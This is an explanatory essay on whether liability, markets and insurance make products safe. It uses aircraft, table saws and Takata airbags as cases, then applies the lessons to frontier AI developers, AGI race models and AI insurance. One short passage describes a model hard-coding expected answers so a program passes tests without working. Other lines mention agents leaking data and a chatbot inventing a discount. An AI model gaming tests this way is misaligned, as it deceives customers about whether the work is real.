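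It may seem odd that a pilot already risking his life would take more care because he could no longer sue. The 2008 version supports this doubt, because it found that the drop was entirely in minor accidents. Its estimate that the law would save 58 lives a year assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as the rest, which its own breakdown does not support. By Tabarrok's account, however, the later version found fewer major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure. Insurers may also have contributed, because an owner's insurer could no longer recover its money from the manufacturer and so had more reason to insist on inspections.

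The makers' liability also had the perverse effect of keeping older aircraft in use. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) calculated that higher liability costs cut sales of new aircraft by 90%, and that flying older ones instead raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Recession and high interest rates also depressed sales in the 1980s, so liability probably didn't cause the whole drop. But making a new product more expensive can clearly lead to deaths if the old one is more dangerous.

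None of this shows whether liability had made the aircraft safer. The 1994 law kept liability for the first 18 years of every new aircraft's life and removed it only after that, when it was too late to affect the design. Pilots' associations lobbied for the law, which suggests that many pilots thought the old system did them more harm than good.

### Would products be as safe without lawsuits?

Polinsky and Shavell go much further, arguing that product liability is often not worth its cost for widely sold products. If a popular car or drug is dangerous, journalists and regulators are likely to notice, so its maker has good reason to be careful even if nobody can sue. Car makers, for example, were fitting electronic stability control, which prevents skids, before any regulation required it. The benefit of lawsuits is therefore only the safety they add beyond what makers would provide anyway.

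They concede that liability could help when customers don't understand a danger. Buyers may not realise that a shield would stop a lawnmower from throwing stones, and a maker might add one for fear of being sued. But a court may overlook the shield's value for the same reason buyers did.

Their evidence comes from three products whose makers faced a surge of lawsuits. The fatal accident rate of small aircraft had been falling for years, but it fell more slowly after liability costs rose. Graham compared road deaths with the volume of litigation from 1950 to 1988 and detected no benefit. Makers of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced an average of two suits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87, but the vaccine stayed the same.

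Lawsuits are also expensive. Victims receive only about 46 cents of every dollar that defendants pay, and lawyers and administration take most of the rest. This overhead does not weaken a firm's incentive to be careful, because the firm loses the full dollar wherever it goes. But for every $1 million that defendants pay, society spends about $540,000 to move $460,000 to victims, many of whom already have some insurance. Unless the compensation is valuable in itself, the threat of suits has to prevent more than $540,000 of harm to justify that expense.

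Goldberg and Zipursky's best reply is that the studies mostly tested the effect of making liability stricter, since most of the rise in litigation followed the move from negligence to strict liability. Even if that change had little effect on safety, it doesn't follow that abolishing liability would also have little effect. Under full abolition, the owner of a burned kitchen would collect nothing from the toaster's maker, even if she could prove that it had known of the danger and ignored it. No study has measured how safe products would be under full abolition.

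They also cite interviews that George Eads and Peter Reuter published in 1983, in which executives of large firms said liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did. The executives added that it was often unclear from court decisions what they should change. Polinsky and Shavell reasonably set such interviews aside because interviews do not measure accidents, but their own accident figures could easily miss a small improvement.

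Lawsuits can also produce the evidence that customers and regulators act on. A plaintiff's lawyer can demand a company's internal test results, but a journalist usually cannot. Without lawsuits, pressure from customers and regulators might weaken too.

The evidence supports Goldberg and Zipursky's view that nobody has made the case for abolishing product liability. Polinsky and Shavell have a stronger case for doubting that ever stricter liability adds much safety when customers and regulators are already watching. They accept that lawsuits are more useful for products with small sales, and for people who never bought the product, since a firm loses no customers by hurting them.

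### SawStop

The table saw seems to fit Polinsky and Shavell's argument because it is widely sold and anyone can see that the blade is dangerous. Yet about 30,000 Americans a year go to an emergency department after touching the blade, and roughly 4,000 of them suffer an amputation. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) put the cost of these injuries, including pain and lost work, at about $4 billion a year. If Americans own ten million table saws, that is $400 a year per saw.

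In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics, invented a brake for table saws that prevents most of the injury when someone touches the blade. The saw puts a weak electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal. A spring then drives a block of aluminium into the teeth, which stops the blade in about five thousandths of a second. The user typically gets a small cut and has to replace the block and the blade.

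Gass offered the brake to the big tool companies, and none took it, though Ryobi came close in 2002. The companies had some ordinary commercial objections: the brake was unproven, it could go off by mistake in wet wood, and Gass wanted a royalty that might reach 8%. The brake would also have more than doubled the price of the cheapest saws, which sold for less than $200.

Liability gave toolmakers reasons both to adopt the brake and to avoid it. A company that did nothing might have to pay injured customers. But if it fitted the brake to one model, anyone hurt by its other models could point to the brake as proof that a safer design was available. If the brake failed, the company might also face a suit that an ordinary saw would not have exposed it to. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes how firms have less reason to introduce products that are safer overall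 if courts are harder on new risks than on familiar ones. SawStop, the company that Gass and his partners founded, later sued the toolmakers, alleging that they had agreed to reject the brake, partly out of fear of such lawsuits. The toolmakers denied it. An appeal court revived part of the case in 2015, but SawStop eventually lost because it had sued too late.

SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004. They cost more than ordinary ones but sold well to schools and professional workshops, so some buyers were willing to pay for safety. The established makers improved their guards, but the Commission saw no clear fall in injuries.

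In 2010 a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, who had badly injured his hand on a cheap Ryobi saw without the brake, and an appeals court upheld the award the next year. The award alarmed the industry, but other juries sided with the makers. Even a hundred such awards a year would come to $150 million, less than 4% of the Commission's estimate of the harm. A maker could reasonably decide that paying for so little of the harm would cost less than adding the brake.

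Patents then became an obstacle to safer saws. Bosch brought out a saw that used a different mechanism to pull the blade away from the hand, and SawStop, whose inventor the industry had turned away, sued. In 2017 a federal trade agency found that Bosch had infringed SawStop's patents and barred the saw from import.

CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) traces the proposed rule to a petition that SawStop's Gass and others filed in April 2003. The Commission issued a first notice in 2011, a full proposal in 2017 and a revised one in 2023. The rule would have required a saw to limit the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe touched the blade at a set speed. In the 2017 analysis, the expected benefits exceeded the costs by at least $600 million a year. Toolmakers objected that they would have to buy a licence from SawStop, which in 2024 promised to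 give up a key patent if the rule took effect.

On 20 August 2025 the Commission said it was dropping the rule, as Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reported, and it made the withdrawal official on 29 September (CPSC, 2025). In a later list of achievements, CPSC says the rule would have given a foreign patent holder a monopoly. A German company had bought SawStop in 2017. The monopoly objection has some force, but SawStop's promise and the approaching expiry of many of its patents had weakened it. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reported that consumer advocates predicted more amputations.

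By then the Commission itself had been weakened. President Trump removed three commissioners in May 2025. A court reinstated them, but the Supreme Court suspended that order, as Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* explains, and by the end of August only the acting chairman was left. The Commission's proposed rule on lithium-ion batteries never appeared in the Federal Register, and senators demanded an explanation by letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). In February 2026 the agency withdrew 2024 guidance that, according to CPSC (2026), had double-counted children's lives when weighing a rule's benefits. Whatever its merits, the change makes rules to protect children harder to justify.

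Polinsky and Shavell's argument for doing without lawsuits relies partly on regulators, and they named the Consumer Product Safety Commission as one. Customers, courts and regulators had more than twenty years to get the brake into ordinary table saws, but by 2026 it was still found mostly in SawStop's own saws.

### Takata

Toolmakers could have paid many more claims than they faced. Takata, a Japanese company that was one of the world's largest airbag suppliers, could not pay the claims against it. An airbag fills in a fraction of a second with gas from a burning chemical. Takata used ammonium nitrate, which was cheap and compact but could break down after years of heat and humidity. The damaged chemical then burned too violently and burst its metal container, throwing fragments at people in the car.

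Takata gave car makers false test data for years. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion: $850 million to car makers, $125 million to injured people and their families, and a $25 million fine. It filed for bankruptcy that June. A Japanese research firm estimated its total liabilities, including the cost of recalls, at about $15 billion. A competitor bought most of the business for about $1.6 billion.

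On those figures, Takata could pay for only about a tenth of the losses. This is an example of the judgment-proof problem, and at s = 0.1 the firm in the earlier worked example spends nothing on safety. Takata had been worth more before the recalls, but still far less than $15 billion. The employees who altered the test results may never have imagined losses that large, so we can't tell how much Takata's limited ability to pay influenced them. But even a well-informed owner who cared only about money would have had too little reason to stop them.

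Car makers paid for most of the replacement airbags. They had much more money than Takata and their own names on the cars, so they had a strong reason to check what they were buying, but price seems to have mattered more. The *New York Times* reported in 2016 that in the late 1990s General Motors had asked its existing supplier, Autoliv, to match Takata's cheaper design, and that Autoliv refused because its engineers considered the ammonium nitrate in it too dangerous.

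The American recall of Takata airbags, the largest in the country's history, eventually covered about 67 million of them. Exploding Takata airbags have killed at least 28 people in the United States. Some died long after the company's bankruptcy, in old cars whose owners had never gotten the free repair.

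## Whether AI developers face the same incentives

Car makers bought Takata's dangerous airbags even though they had engineers and test tracks. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, sell to law firms, programmers and schoolchildren, few of whom can test what they buy. Some people who know the industry well still expect commercial pressure to make AI safe.

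### An unreliable product is hard to sell

A car is useful without seat belts, but a business has little use for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself with access to files, email or payments) that it can't rely on. A commenter on *ceselder's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, already has commercial value for this reason. Customers don't want an agent that leaks personal information. The commenter thinks alignment is probably the main obstacle to the commercial use of agents.

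This pressure can be strong. Suppose an agent saves a company $50 of staff time on each task, but one task in a hundred ends in a mistake that costs $10,000 to fix. The mistakes cost an average of $100 a task, so the company would lose money using the agent even if it were free. If the developer cuts the error rate to one in a thousand, the mistakes cost $10 a task and the agent is worth up to $40 a task. As in Oi's argument about informed buyers, the customer bears the loss, notices it and will pay to avoid it.

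*Why AI Safety Should Be For Profit*, an essay on the same site, adds lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff as incentives. It compares AI safety to computer security, where expensive break-ins created a market for firms such as CrowdStrike. Staff may have more influence in AI than they had at Boeing, because few people can build a frontier model and competitors are eager to hire them. But many of them own shares in their employer, so they gain if it wins the AI race.

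In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the path of earlier technologies. For decades Americans held drivers responsible for car safety. Once they began to hold manufacturers responsible, the argument goes, selling badly engineered cars no longer made business sense. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI safety "is amenable to well-understood market and regulatory interventions" and needs no extraordinary step such as a pause. The history of cars supports him on the need for regulation, since American car makers moved slowly on seat belts and airbags until federal rules and published crash tests sped them up.

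Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, explains that market incentives can favour safety in aviation and self-driving cars because people can tell who caused the harm and the law makes someone liable for it. It gives social media as an example of an industry where market incentives fail to favour safety.

Some AI harms fall on customers who can trace them to a product, and others fall on people who can't. An office that loses files to a faulty agent knows where to complain, but a pensioner who loses his savings to a fraudster can't tell which chatbot, if any, wrote the letters. The fraudster won't pay extra for a model that refuses to help him. Honest customers gain little from that refusal, and they lose a little when the model mistakenly refuses a harmless request.

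Customers also reward only what they can check. If a customer asks for a program that passes certain tests, a model can write the expected answers into the code, so the program passes without working. The customer will probably find out when they use the program, and the model's developer then has a reason to fix the model. But customers give the developer no such reason to fix a fault that never appears in ordinary use.

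Carelessness doesn't reliably drive a company out of business either. Boeing still sells the 737 MAX after two crashes and an $18 billion loss. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of AI, argues that firms which cut corners have stayed competitive even after massive settlements. It cites xAI, which won a Defense Department contract in July 2025 while its chatbot was still calling itself Adolf Hitler, though one contract doesn't show how many other customers xAI lost.

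### Why the usual incentives may be weaker

Askell and colleagues, who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation in 2019, started from the same economics as Oi. They identified three outside incentives for firms to make safe products: markets, liability law and regulation. They argued that all three apply to AI developers, but probably less strongly than in other industries.

Markets work badly when buyers can't judge the risk. Airline passengers can't inspect aviation software, and neural networks are even harder to inspect because even specialists struggle to explain their decisions. If buyers wait to see which products fail, the public is exposed to the first failures, some of which might be irreversible. The developer may not know the risk either, because a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. A regulator with the same poor information may be too strict or too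 lenient.

Third parties bear much of the harm from AI. A court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, but the defendants suffer from its errors. Other harms, such as a loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse for any court to assign to one company.

Rules have their own problems. Writing them takes detailed technical knowledge, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. Automated systems can also do damage faster than people can react, as trading programs have done in sudden stock-market crashes.

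AI might advance too quickly for markets and courts to get the feedback they depend on. Askell and colleagues imagine a company that gets more than ten years ahead of everyone else in cyberattack and defence. Most of the value of that lead would not come from satisfying customers. In Klein and Leffler's account, a firm behaves honestly because it wants to keep selling, but a company that expects one decisive win has less reason to care about future sales.

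These arguments depend on whoever comes first gaining a large advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies that enter a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

Askell and colleagues also ask why drug makers, who likewise gain from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom. The explanation they find most plausible, which they do not test, is that firms in established industries already bear more of the cost of safety failures. Regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers together raise "the bottom" to a level most people accept. A drug maker can't gain six months on a rival by skipping safety trials, because it may not sell the drug without them. But the United States only began requiring evidence of safety before sale in 1938, a year after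 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people.

Some of their worries have eased since 2019. Frontier developers now have millions of paying customers, who quickly discover ordinary failures. Developers routinely test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and the European Union and California have passed laws that cover the most capable models. No company is publicly known to have gained a ten-year lead over its competitors.

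Other changes have made the problem worse. Several developers are now close enough that the leader can fall behind after a short delay, and Askell and colleagues expected small gaps between companies to make them hurry. Models also work for longer without supervision, so a fault can do more damage before anybody notices.

Firms can sometimes escape a race to the bottom by cooperating. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help: firms trust one another, gain a lot if all take care, lose little if a rival cheats, gain little by cheating themselves, and suffer badly if all cheat. Airlines meet several of these conditions, so aviation is a useful place to see how companies adopt AI.

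### AI in aviation

Will Hunt's 2020 report, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, draws partly on interviews with people in the aviation industry. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) describes its main findings. Companies were using AI to plan routes, support decisions and predict when parts would need maintenance, but they were not giving it full control of flights. They invested in testing without being told to. Military aviation was even more cautious than commercial aviation. Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety, and some preliminary signs of a gentle race to the top.

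According to Gupta, companies feared losses like those Boeing suffered over the 737 MAX, and they knew that one firm's accident makes travellers nervous about every firm's aircraft. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its planes were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. Certification also takes so long that a new system may earn nothing for years.

Boeing's record is a reason for caution about these findings. The MAX passed certification with dangerous flight-control software, although that software was ordinary automation rather than AI. People may also describe their own industry as more careful than it is. The interviews took place before chatbots became a mass-market product, so they are evidence about aviation at that time rather than about frontier developers now.

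Certification is the main obstacle to applying the findings more widely. In 2020 there was no settled way to show that an AI system was safe enough to fly an aircraft, so aviation companies waited. Chatbot developers had no settled way to show that their products were safe either, but they could release them without a regulator's certification. AI was also a small addition to a product that already made money for aircraft makers, while a frontier developer that doesn't release models has little else to sell.

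### Racing towards a prize nobody should want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models what happens when nothing forces AI developers to wait. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety makes AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it delays AGI's arrival and so lowers the firm's chance of being first. The first firm gains an enormous prize, while a catastrophe harms every firm, including those that stayed out of the race.

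In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms still race.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows why a firm might do this. The first firm to build AGI gains $100 billion if all goes well, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm's owners the equivalent of $500 billion. Winning is worth

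0.8 × $100 billion − 0.2 × $500 billion = −$20 billion,

so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But four firms are already racing, and a fifth is deciding whether to join. If it stays out, it still faces the 20% chance of catastrophe, an expected loss of $100 billion. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of being first, which is worth $16 billion and reduces its expected loss to $84 billion. So it joins. It would stay out only if its own entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 23%.

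The owners in this example could lose far more than they could win, but this hardly restrains them because they face most of that loss whatever they do. A penalty makes a firm careful only to the extent that the firm's conduct changes its chance of incurring it. Careful airlines had the same problem when one careless competitor frightened passengers away from all of them.

In an analysis described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A public project that puts safety first could have a similar effect. Limiting firms' access to computing power doesn't always help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more dangerous when there are more. The authors also point out that firms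 may ask for common rules out of self-interest, because rules that slow everyone reduce the pressure on each firm to cut corners.

The model's results depend on some assumptions that are open to doubt. If the second firm can copy the first within months, winning is worth much less. If work on alignment also makes a product easier to sell, as the commenter on LessWrong argued, then spending on safety doesn't always slow a firm down, and competition might encourage some of it. The finding about splitting the industry assumes a fixed pool of resources, but investors may put in more money as competition grows. The model also assumes a race with one finish line, whereas real developers sell one AI system after another and can lose customers along the way. The finding that needs the fewest assumptions is that the risk of a disaster harming everybody may not make any single firm careful.

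*The Suicide Region* (2025), another model of the race, concludes that developers will stop only if they themselves bear the losses from ruin. A firm considering an irreversible step normally gains by waiting, because it may learn that the step is a mistake. In a race, it loses that benefit because a competitor may win in the meantime. The paper calculates how much liability would make waiting worthwhile for a developer again.

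### Making developers pay

An AI developer in the United States can already face a lawsuit, because no law exempts software in general. But software companies have mostly avoided liability by disclaiming it in the terms customers accept. Ball (2025), in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, warns that this protection is weakening. A federal appeals court let victims sue Snap over a feature that displayed how fast its users were driving, and a family has sued the chatbot company Character.AI over a boy's suicide.

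Ball fears that lawsuits will harm AI as he thinks they have harmed other American industries. He points out that vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and social media all developed with some protection from liability. Lawsuits also compensate victims erratically, with large payments for a lucky few. For most commercial uses, he would prefer contracts that divide the risk in advance. A developer might promise to cover millions of dollars of losses for a florist but much less for a hospital, and AI systems could negotiate the terms. Developers that took part and published basic safety information would gain protection from lawsuits. He also considers two compromises that are more conventional: a central regulator, or immunity for companies that follow the industry's best practices.

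The main weakness of Ball's contracts, which a reader points out in a reply below his essay, is that an injured bystander hasn't signed one. Ball would let contracts include compensation for third parties, but the developer and its customer both save money by agreeing on as little of it as possible. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum, so they would still have to decide how much developers should owe third parties.

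Legal scholars disagree about how liability law should apply to AI. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, expects existing law to adapt, as it did to the internet. Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, favours negligence because it is flexible and accounts for AI's benefits to people who don't pay for it. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would make AI companies pay for all physical injuries arising from their systems, even if no one was careless, because the companies can prevent injuries more cheaply and consumers are hard to deter. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, think different uses of AI need different rules.

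Logue has the stronger case on physical injuries. Under negligence, a court must decide what a careful developer would have done, and frontier AI has few settled practices for comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes developers' safety practices, testing and governance as highly opaque, which makes carelessness even harder to prove. Strict liability avoids most of that inquiry. The ALI Adviser, a legal publication, describes another way to avoid it. If a model does something that would be theft or deceit if a person did it, the victim could bring the case before a jury without further proof that the developer was careless.

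The judgment-proof problem remains under all of these rules. At $13 million a life, a disaster that killed a million people would cause $13 trillion of harm, and a developer worth $1 trillion could pay for less than 8% of it. To solve this, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts hold developers strictly liable. After a smaller accident that the developer could afford to pay for, courts would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same conduct had risked.

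The sums can be large. For example, a flaw in the $1 trillion company's model might have a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million accident and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing the $13 trillion disaster.

| | Chance per year | Harm | Expected harm | Part the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 1% | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Disaster | 0.001% | $13 trillion | $130 million | $10 million |
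| Total | | | $131 million | $11 million |

The company's s is about 0.08. To raise it to 1, a court would have to add $12 billion to the damages after the accident, because a 1% annual chance of paying $12 billion has an expected cost of $120 million a year, which is the missing amount.

The proposal's great advantage is that the company pays before the disaster, while it still can. But a court would need to know the chance of a disaster that has never occurred. If the chance were one in a million, the right amount would be $1.2 billion, and if it were one in 10,000, it would be $120 billion. American law also normally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit Weil wants to drop, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In this example they are 120 times the compensation. The threat of these damages also has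 no effect if no smaller accidents precede the disaster, or if the smaller accidents have other causes.

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, so that a small company with few assets couldn't avoid paying damages. By Shavell's reasoning, this would encourage care only if insurers could tell careful developers from reckless ones. Also, no private insurer could cover a $13 trillion loss.

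Ball thinks liability does little to prevent catastrophes. He says the evidence suggests that managers tend to ignore such extreme losses. This is a good objection to relying on damages after a disaster, but a weaker one to Weil's punitive damages, because finance directors do think about risks like a 1% chance of losing $12 billion. They would have to believe that a court would award the money. For catastrophes, Ball suggests technical standards or shared insurance like the federally supported scheme for American nuclear plants. Standards would bind even a developer with little money, but somebody must first know what to require.

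### Comparing AI with the older industries

Safety incentives worked best in the older industries where five conditions held. The table separates ordinary AI failures, such as wrong answers and lost files, from catastrophes that could kill very large numbers of people.

| Condition | Electrical goods | Airlines | Cars | AI: ordinary failures | AI: catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims are customers | Partly: householders, but also linemen and neighbours | Mostly | Partly: occupants, but also pedestrians | Often | Hardly matters |
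| Failures are visible | Fires usually are | Yes | Crashes are, design faults less so | Often | Perhaps too late |
| Failures are small and repeated | Yes | Near-misses are, crashes are not | Yes | Yes | No |
| The firm can pay | Usually, but not obscure battery makers | Mostly, with insurance | Usually, but Takata could not | Large developers can | No |
| The firm can measure the risk | Yes, in a laboratory | Largely, with shared data | Largely, with crash tests | Partly | Poorly |

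Businesses that use an AI agent usually suffer from its mistakes themselves, so they have reason to choose a better one. Sometimes the harm falls on someone else, such as a job applicant whom a faulty screening tool rejects. Buyers have little reason to pay to prevent catastrophes, even though many of the victims would be customers, because somebody who pays more for a safer chatbot reduces the world's risk by a tiny amount and shares that benefit with everybody else. Better information helps a lot with ordinary failures, but it would not solve this problem.

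Users notice many ordinary failures within minutes but miss some, such as a plausible error in a long report. Everyone would see a catastrophe, but by then it would be too late to use the information. The useful evidence would come earlier, in a developer's own records of near misses, which outsiders normally can't see.

Ordinary AI failures are small and very frequent. Unlike airline passengers, a chatbot's users can learn from experience how reliable it is, often in an afternoon. Developers can therefore improve their products quickly through trial and error. This method can't be relied on to prevent catastrophes, because they would have to happen first. Developers might learn from near-misses instead, as the aviation industry does, but only if they recognise them and the people who can act on them find out. All copies of a model share its faults, so a fault that appears only in rare circumstances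 could cause failures in many places at once.

A large developer can pay for lost files and most individual injuries. A start-up may not be able to, and someone who publishes a model for free download may have no money at all. A company's size makes little difference in a catastrophe, since even the $1 trillion developer would leave others to bear more than nine-tenths of the loss.

Developers can estimate how often a model makes common mistakes by giving it thousands of tasks, if the tasks resemble real use. Rare disasters are much harder to measure. Even if every trial perfectly copied real conditions, a developer would need about 300,000 trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the chance was below one in 100,000 per trial. Real conditions include determined criminals and uses that nobody has thought of, and no laboratory can reproduce them all. Underwriters Laboratories could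 test an asbestos sheet by trying to burn it, but nobody has an equally direct test of whether a model will contribute to a catastrophe.

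## How insurers, customers and rivals have affected AI developers' safety work

Insurers have had to decide whether to cover AI without such a test, and many have sought the option of refusing. More than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from policies they sell to businesses, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By April, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests.

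### What the exclusions remove

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry. Since January 2026 it has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The broadest removes general liability cover for injuries, property damage and wrongs such as defamation that arise from generative AI. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a much wider clause, which would end cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that a plaintiff would only have to allege that AI was involved for this exclusion to apply.

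Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability filings across 49 states by mid-2026. But insurers may never use some of the wording they file. AIG says it adopts the standard forms automatically, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. CSIS reports that AIG has no current plans to apply the exclusion.

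Cyber policies, which cover losses from hacking, have changed less. In August 2026, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reported that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their wording applied to AI. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Stewarts, said AI exclusions were still uncommon in those policies in December.

Many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers call this silent cover. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, put more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure in this category. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that some people in the industry see such warnings as part of a campaign to sell new policies. Even if the true share is lower,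 an insurer can't offer a business a lower premium for using AI carefully if it has never asked how the business uses AI.

Past losses are a poor guide to pricing AI insurance. CSIS lists losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a discount that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. Insurers also can't see which models their customers run, or whether the safeguards those customers claim to have exist.

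Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied on insurers' public statements, which may not match what insurers would pay. Among the hardest cases, they consider only one problem really new: thousands of businesses depend on the same few models, so a single fault could cause losses at all those businesses.

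If an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss, it can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. If all the customers instead rely on one AI model, which has a 1% chance a year of failing everywhere at once, the expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake.

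CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, but their effect on safety is harder to predict. If insurers cannot tell careful users of AI from careless ones, a large company may take more care without cover than with it, as in Shavell's model. But a person injured by an uninsured small company may get nothing, and no insurer has a reason to inspect either company.

### Policies that come with a test

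A few insurers do sell AI cover, and several want to examine the system first. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold a performance guarantee called aiSure since 2018. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's of London insurers, requires continuing checks of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. In February, Chaucer and Armilla (2026) announced a combined policy that includes certification of the model.

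| Seller | What the policy pays for | Reported limit | Condition of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI tool performing worse than an agreed level | $50 million | Agreeing a measure of performance |
| Armilla | Wrong or invented answers, poor performance, breaches of regulations | $25 million or more | Continuing checks of the model |
| AIUC | Losses caused by AI agents | $50 million | Certification, with yearly audits and quarterly tests |

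AIUC's arrangement most resembles the early Underwriters Laboratories. Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements on matters such as security, reliability and privacy. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate, while an outside firm, Schellman, collects evidence and writes the audit report (Schellman, 2026). The voice-software company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance this way. According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures.

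*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* finds several weaknesses in the scheme. A company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor. It also decides which products to submit, because the standard doesn't define an AI agent. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The article compares this to credit rating agencies, which earned their income from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

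AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on any agent they wrongly certified, which is also why fire insurers wanted strict tests from Underwriters Laboratories. But Lloyd's insurers back AIUC, so the strength of its incentive depends on how much of each loss it bears itself.

There is less evidence that safer companies pay lower premiums. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* expects companies with good oversight of their AI to be "better positioned" as underwriting changes, and PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* suggests premiums may increasingly depend on monitoring and limits on what agents may do. Both are predictions, but some insurers have started asking more questions, and Beazley makes cover conditional on answers about how a company governs its AI. These steps still fall far short of the discount fire insurers gave for approved wiring.

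Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent for AI insurance. In a 2025 study cited by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have encouraged more attacks. AI insurers could face similar pressure to ask few questions. In October 2026 Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that if they excluded AI risks, it would advise clients to buy cover elsewhere.

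Businesses seem to want insurance against AI risks. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers and found that more than 90% saw a need for it, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums. Interest was higher among companies that used AI heavily or had had a serious incident. If mostly risky customers buy, premiums rise and careful customers drop out, much as good cars disappear from the used-car market in Akerlof's model.

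The cover may also be narrower than buyers expect. Bloomberg Law reports that some policies insure only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude systems the customer can't explain. Read literally, that exclusion could apply to most products built on large language models.

### The developers' own insurance

Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI or build products on other companies' models. The frontier developers need far more cover than anyone sells. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". The *Financial Times* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026)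 reports that Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times that amount, and that the company's insurance did not pay for all of it.

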